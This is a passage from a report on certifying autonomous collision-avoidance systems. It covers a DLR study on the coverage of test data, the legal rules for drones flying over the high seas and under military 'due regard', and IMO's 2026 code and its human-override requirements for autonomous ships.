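DLR's second paper of August 2026, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, concerns the data developers use to test a network. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated encounters matched the conditions in which the system is meant to work, but did not test whether the networks' outputs were correct.

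Their method takes one quantity at a time, such as the height difference between the aircraft, and divides its range into bins. Every bin must contain some data. The proportions must also be close to a target distribution, which the team measures in two ways. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all bins of P × ln(P / Q)

Here P is the share of data a bin should have and Q is the share it has. A perfect match gives zero. If two bins should each hold half the data but hold 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51, just inside the range that Stefani and colleagues class as a failure. The other measure, Cramér's V, also compares the shares but is less sensitive to empty bins. The team rejected the more familiar chi-squared test because, with this much data, it failed even an almost perfect match.

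The method was applied to 1.97 million rows of data for each system, taken from earlier simulations run for a different purpose. Four of the eight quantities failed on divergence: height difference, the aircraft's own vertical speed, bearing and relative heading. Relative heading also failed on Cramér's V. The height differences covered 93% of the intended range, but most were within 500 feet of zero, so the data included few encounters with a large difference.

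That failure may have more to do with the target than with the data. The team had no operational records and assumed a broad bell curve for height, although they acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster near zero. They also chose the pass marks themselves, since EASA sets none.

Checking one quantity at a time can miss absent combinations. A data set could have many fast climbs and close encounters but no fast climbs during close encounters. DLR is developing a separate check for this. The simulated aircraft flew at about 865 feet per second, more than four times the speed built into the horizontal safety net, so the safety net would need new simulations.

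A safety net depends less on such data than most networks do, because its developers can check every grid point. Nobody can list every possible input to a network that finds aircraft in camera images, so its approval would depend heavily on whether the test set includes enough images of gliders, low sun and cluttered backgrounds, and on whether the regulator accepts the developer's estimate of how often each occurs.

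## What changes over the sea?

An unmanned aircraft far out at sea gets much less outside help in avoiding other traffic than one over land. Coastal radar cannot detect low traffic beyond the horizon, so controllers often cannot see it. More than 12 nautical miles offshore, no country has sovereignty over the airspace. Civil aircraft there must follow ICAO's rules of the air, but military and other state aircraft may depart from them if they fly with "due regard" for civil traffic.

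### Civil flights beyond 12 miles

Article 12 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, requires civil flights over the high seas to follow the rules of the air in the Convention's Annex 2. *Harmonizing Unmanned Aircraft Operations over the High Seas*, an ICAO paper from the United States, explains that countries can write their own drone rules for their own airspace but must comply with the Convention and Annex 2 more than 12 nautical miles offshore.

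Other articles of the Chicago Convention add requirements that suit a crewed aeroplane better than a drone. Article 8 requires states to control pilotless aircraft so that they do not endanger civil aircraft. For international navigation, Article 31 requires a certificate of airworthiness, Article 32 requires licensed crew, and Article 29 requires the aircraft to carry its documents. In ICAO's *Prioritization of Measures Addressing UAS Operations over High Seas Airspace* (2025), the United States argued that the lack of suitable standards "effectively prohibited" civil unmanned flights over the high seas, including low-risk work such as inspecting oil rigs. It asked ICAO for interim measures that would let countries use special airworthiness certificates and domestic pilot licences. It also suggested QR codes instead of paper documents on board.

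Adams & Reese's *AUVSI XPONENTIAL Recap* (2026), by a former FAA lawyer, still called for an interim arrangement in June 2026. ICAO's new operating rules for remotely piloted aircraft have probably been postponed to 2030, so they do not meet that need in the meantime.

An operator would be unwise to assume that a flight over the sea is exempt from the articles on certificates and licences because it returns to US airspace without crossing another country. Some operators argue that such a flight is not international, so only the rules of the air apply. The FAA and ICAO have generally disregarded this argument, and the same reasoning would exempt an airliner flying from Chicago to Hawaii from most international standards. Adams & Reese also reject it, partly because Article 12 explicitly mentions the high seas. This is a weaker objection, because Article 12 only shows that the rules of the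 air apply there, which the operators already accept.

### A delivery to an offshore platform

The FAA gave Skyways a waiver to fly from Louisiana to an offshore platform, a route that crosses a legal boundary 12 nautical miles out. Up to that boundary, the FAA can waive its own regulations if it is satisfied with the operator's safety case. A 2024 law made this easier by letting the agency waive many regulations for unmanned aircraft without a lengthy exemption process.

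That law does not let the FAA waive the Convention. Domestic permission can cover the whole flight to a platform 11 miles out. If the platform is 40 miles out, the drone flies 28 miles through airspace where the operator must also satisfy Annex 2 and, on the FAA's usual reading, the Convention's articles on airworthiness and licensing. The collision risk may be the same on both sides of the 12-mile line. The proposed Part 108 would not remove these requirements because it would apply only in domestic airspace.

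Adams & Reese advise operators to request one specific corridor and to support the request with evidence on the control link, detect-and-avoid performance, weather at sea, link failures and traffic without transponders. They expect useful data from an overwater trial in Louisiana, part of a federal pilot programme, and from a Texas programme of flights around oil platforms within 12 miles of the coast. Operators can use the Texas flights to test sensors and links in realistic conditions, but the results will not show which certificate a drone needs farther from the coast.

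### What "due regard" requires

The Chicago Convention does not apply to state aircraft (those in military, customs and police service), but Article 3(d) requires countries to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write regulations for them. The Convention does not define the phrase, so each country decides what its own crews must do.

The Department of Defense's *Use of International Airspace by U.S. Military Aircraft* (2015) sets out the American rules. Routine flights from one place to another normally follow ICAO procedures. Flights that cannot, such as classified missions or aircraft-carrier operations, must meet at least one of several conditions for keeping apart from other traffic. The British conditions below come from a draft of the Military Aviation Authority's *Rules of the Air* (2025). The Authority, which regulates UK military aviation, has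 since issued the final version.

| Means of separation | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Eyesight | Clear weather, with the commander or an observer continuously watching the airspace around the unmanned aircraft | Clear weather, under visual flight rules |
| Radar on a ship, on land or on another aircraft | Continuous surveillance by a facility in contact with the aircraft | Radar surveillance and control |
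| Radar on the aircraft itself | Crewed aircraft only | Radar with qualified operators |
| Detect and avoid | A system certified by the military service | Any method that detects conflicting traffic and informs the commander in time to act |

Under the American rules, an unmanned aircraft with a radar qualifies only if the radar is part of a certified system that can keep the aircraft apart from others. This is sensible, since a radar that detects traffic is of little use if nobody receives the warning.

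The British wording for detect and avoid requires a person to receive the information and decide what to do. An aircraft that has lost its link would no longer meet that requirement, even if it could avoid traffic automatically. The American wording can cover an automatic system if the service certifies it. Neither country sets a risk ratio or a minimum distance in these rules.

The manual of Britain's Military Aviation Authority had mistakenly required unmanned aircraft flying under due regard to use segregated airspace, which is closed to other traffic. *Operating Uncrewed Air Systems Outside of UK Territorial Airspace* (2026) removed that requirement on 23 February. Inside British airspace, a military drone flying beyond visual line of sight still needs either an approved detect-and-avoid system or a layered approach that uses segregated or controlled airspace. Over the high seas, its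 protection against collision now depends on how well the crew meets one of the four conditions.

Countries also disagree about how much freedom due regard gives. Maluf-Mas (2025) contrasts the US view, in which state aircraft may operate independently of civil controllers, with that of states that demand further procedures. China interprets due regard as forbidding foreign military operations in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast.

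Controllers still have to deal with the resulting traffic. The United Arab Emirates told ICAO that many aircraft fly under due regard through busy airspace over international waters, and asked for rules on unmanned aircraft. An FAA paper for ICAO (2015) recommends settling a flight's status before the aircraft leaves the controller's frequency. Otherwise, the controller may not know whether the crew is still relying on controllers for separation.

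### What a ship can see

A ship with a suitable radar can provide the surveillance that the American rules require, but only as far as the horizon. A standard approximation gives the limit:

range in nautical miles ≈ 1.23 × (√h + √H)

Here h is the height of the radar antenna and H is the height of the aircraft, both in feet. Rough seas or a small target can shorten the range.

Suppose a frigate with a radar antenna at 100 feet sends an unmanned helicopter, flying at 2,500 feet, to inspect a fishing boat 50 miles away. The ship's radar can detect aircraft at that height up to 74 miles away, but aircraft at 400 feet only within 37 miles. When the unmanned helicopter reaches the fishing boat, the crew can still see it on radar but can't see a civil helicopter below it at 400 feet. If the unmanned helicopter descends to 400 feet for a closer look, the crew loses it from radar too.

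The crew needs another way to show due regard before the aircraft gets that far. A patrol aircraft flying at 10,000 feet could detect traffic at 400 feet on its radar from almost 150 miles away. Otherwise, the unmanned helicopter needs its own certified detect-and-avoid system.

Under the American rules, a ship can provide the surveillance for a drone too small for the radar to detect if the ship can watch the surrounding airspace and knows the drone's position by other means, such as a position report over the control link.

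Combining the drone's satellite position with the ship's radar position for other traffic introduces an error, because converting a radar bearing into a position depends on the ship's heading. A heading error of one degree shifts traffic 30 miles away by about 3,200 feet, which is most of the 4,000-foot limit for remaining well clear. If the same radar tracks both aircraft, the shift affects both and largely cancels out.

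### Satellite delay, helicopters and moving decks

Beyond the horizon, the control link usually runs through a satellite. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and back down. An alert to the pilot and the command in reply together take at least 0.48 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 320 knots get about 260 feet nearer in that time. Processing adds delay, while satellites in lower orbits reduce the signal's travel time.

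A half-second link delay is small compared with the 17 seconds that NASA's remote pilots took to respond to a corrective alert. It matters more for a resolution advisory, where it takes up about a tenth of the five-second limit. Losing the link altogether is more dangerous, because far from land there may be no controller who can see the aircraft and warn other traffic.

Low-flying helicopters are a particular problem around ships and platforms because they descend, slow down and turn to land, which makes predictions based on straight-line flight less accurate. A drone inspecting the same platform is likely to be below 1,000 feet, where ACAS Xu issues no resolution advisories by default. The British rules advise a pilot who enters cloud unexpectedly, without a radar service, to avoid areas of offshore helicopter activity. A drone operator may get better protection from agreeing flight times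 with the helicopter company than from adding another sensor.

The drone must also avoid vessels and offshore structures. British rules make the aircraft commander personally responsible for this. A detect-and-avoid system built to find aircraft may not detect a crane or a mast, so the operator needs charts, height limits or another sensor to avoid them.

An unmanned aircraft launched from a ship has a landing place that moves. A ship sailing at 15 knots is 30 nautical miles from the launch point after two hours, so a return position stored at take-off soon becomes useless. The aircraft needs regular updates on the ship's position, and a safe place to wait if they stop. The well-clear limits for airports are of little use here because they are based on a fixed runway and a familiar traffic pattern.

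### The 2026 code for unmanned ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is non-mandatory, which gives member states a chance to test the rules before they become binding (IMO, 2026).

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The code excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. A ship with a full crew can fall under the code if, for example, software takes over its navigation.

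Every ship must have a human master, who remains responsible whatever the software is doing. The master may work ashore in a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can share a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. Before taking over, a new master needs enough time and information to understand the situation.

Under the code, the crew and remote operators should be able to:

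- understand and interpret what the system reports;
- supervise it and, where appropriate, verify its decisions; and
- intervene or override it if necessary.

These people should always be ready to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task". That standard is very demanding, and perhaps impossible to meet if the software fails during a close encounter. To support it, the code requires "ample time", but does not specify how many seconds or minutes. The override must be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls.

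Leite Neves da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the main risk is a "capability gap", in which a master has the responsibility but lacks the information, time or means to act on it. This could happen, for instance, when one operations centre runs several ships. The code requires a separate staffing document for each ship and a way to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation. Adding a second ship may also require a review of the original approval. These precautions are useful, but they do not establish how many ships one person can supervise.

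The code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones, whereas the FAA's proposal would make some crewed aircraft give way to small drones.

### Why the collision regulations are hard to program

An autonomous ship must follow the same collision regulations as any other ship. These date from 1972 and rely heavily on a sailor's judgement. They require a ship to proceed at a "safe speed", take avoiding action "in ample time" and pass at a "safe distance", but give no numbers for any of these. Two miles might be a prudent distance in the open ocean but is impossible in a channel half a mile wide.

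Aviation had the same difficulty with "well clear" and settled on a few numerical limits for different situations. Ships would need many more, since a safe distance also depends on depth, visibility, wind and how quickly each ship can turn.

When two ships are on crossing courses, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way, and the second ship must hold its course and speed. The second ship may act once it becomes "apparent" that the first is not taking appropriate action, and it must act once the first can no longer avoid a collision alone.

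An engineer programming the second ship has to decide how long it should wait before treating the other ship as having failed to give way. The last safe moment to act depends on how sharply the other ship can turn, and the software may not have that information. If the second ship acts too soon, it may turn into the path of a ship that was about to give way, but if it waits too long, there may be no room left to avoid a collision.

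TCAS II and ACAS X reduce this risk by coordinating their advisories. The collision regulations have no automatic equivalent. A ship in sight of another signals a turn to starboard with one short blast of its whistle, and the crews may talk by radio. Ships also broadcast their positions through AIS, a maritime counterpart of ADS-B. In May 2026 IMO adopted rules for an alternative to AIS, called VDES, which carries more data and can authenticate the sender. IMO expects the rules to take effect on 1 January 2028. Ships could use VDES to send each other their planned manoeuvres, but regulators would still have to decide what a ship must do when it receives one.

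The regulations also allow a ship to depart from a rule when necessary to avoid immediate danger, and require the precautions of ordinary good seamanship. A ship correctly programmed with every steering rule could therefore still break the regulations.

The new code does little to settle these questions. It requires "timely" decisions based on a risk assessment, and manoeuvres that do not create another intolerable risk. Each project has to turn these requirements into distances and times for its own ship and route.

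### What a classification society assesses

The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, decides whether to approve the ship. The flag state can delegate surveys and certificates to a classification society, such as Norway-based DNV, which inspects ships and sets technical standards for them.

According to Kasimatis in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, DNV's frameworks cover the operating concept, the individual systems, remote operations, the company's management and the competence of its operators. Approval is still case by case. The applicant describes how the ship will operate, identifies the hazards and limits, explains what happens after a failure, and supports all this with tests.

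A company that wants to run a container ship from an operations centre ashore first agrees the concept and evaluation criteria with the flag state, then submits a preliminary design. If simulations and system tests then succeed, the flag state can issue provisional certificates for full-scale trials in a specified area and period. The ship needs a final certificate, and the operations centre needs one for each ship it controls.

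This process assesses the ship, the link and the people ashore as one operation. American aviation regulators approve a detect-and-avoid unit separately from its installation. The maritime approach should make it easier to find faults in how the parts work together, like those in Reliable Robotics' flight tests. But without a common equipment standard, the next shipowner may have to prove much of what an earlier one already proved.

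Kasimatis defends the voluntary code as a way to improve safety rules through experience. That experience so far includes the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, which has operated under human supervision since 2022. In IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, Japan describes trials with four ships and two operations centres. These examples provide only limited evidence of how autonomous ships would behave in crowded international waters.

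### Minutes instead of seconds

The table compares the earlier pair of aircraft, each flying at 160 knots, with two ships that meet head-on at 15 knots each.

| | Unmanned aircraft | Unmanned ship |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 8 nautical miles | 90 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Distance closed in 17 seconds | 1.5 nautical miles | 0.14 nautical miles |
| Minimum separation | 4,000 feet horizontally or 450 feet vertically en route, plus a time limit | "Safe distance" |
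| Safety target | A risk ratio, such as 0.18 | The safety expected of a conventional ship |

The extra time makes a human override much more useful at sea. A remote pilot who receives a resolution advisory can usually do little more than stop a manoeuvre that has become dangerous. A master with 16 minutes can check the radar, call the other ship and reject the software's plan before the ship begins to turn.

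Ships also respond slowly, so the time available to act is shorter than the time to collision. Suppose a 300-metre ship needs 15 times its length, or 2.4 nautical miles, to stop. In the head-on example, a master who takes over when the other ship is two miles away has four minutes and can no longer stop in time, though turning may still avoid a collision. In a narrow channel, there may be no room to turn.

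The master also has to be paying attention. Sixteen minutes are of little use if the master spends the first ten dealing with an alarm on another ship. The code calls for watchkeeping duties that keep operators attentive, but it does not specify how to test whether they do. Leite Neves da Luz suggests trials in which operators must override the system under time pressure, with poor connections and competing alerts from several ships. These trials would be more informative than counting safe voyages.

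A ship must have planned fallback states in case the link fails. These might include slowing down or anchoring, whereas an aeroplane has to keep flying. A ship that stops in a busy lane becomes an obstacle, so the code requires a risk assessment of each fallback state.

The maritime code's lack of a numerical safety target is harder to defend. An aviation regulator can compare a detect-and-avoid system's risk ratio with a threshold. The maritime code leaves the applicant and the flag state to agree what "expected of a conventional ship" means, so two countries could accept different levels of risk for the same ship. Engineers could build encounter models from AIS records, as they did from aircraft radar tracks. A common set of simulated encounters would show whether one system avoids collisions better than another, although it would not cover every aspect of good seamanship.

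### The committee's December meeting

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee had made no further decision on the code by 5 December 2026. The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), which does not list the code among the mandatory amendments for adoption.

The committee agreed in May to begin an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will report how the voluntary code works. Its working group ran out of time to design the phase and left it for December. The draft instructions for the December session include a standard reporting form and a plan for storing the data. If the form covers only accidents and completed voyages, IMO will learn little about overrides that came too late.

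IMO plans to start developing a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations told the committee in May that these dates were unrealistic and suggested that the code enter into force in 2036. The working group kept the 2030 target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit that date.
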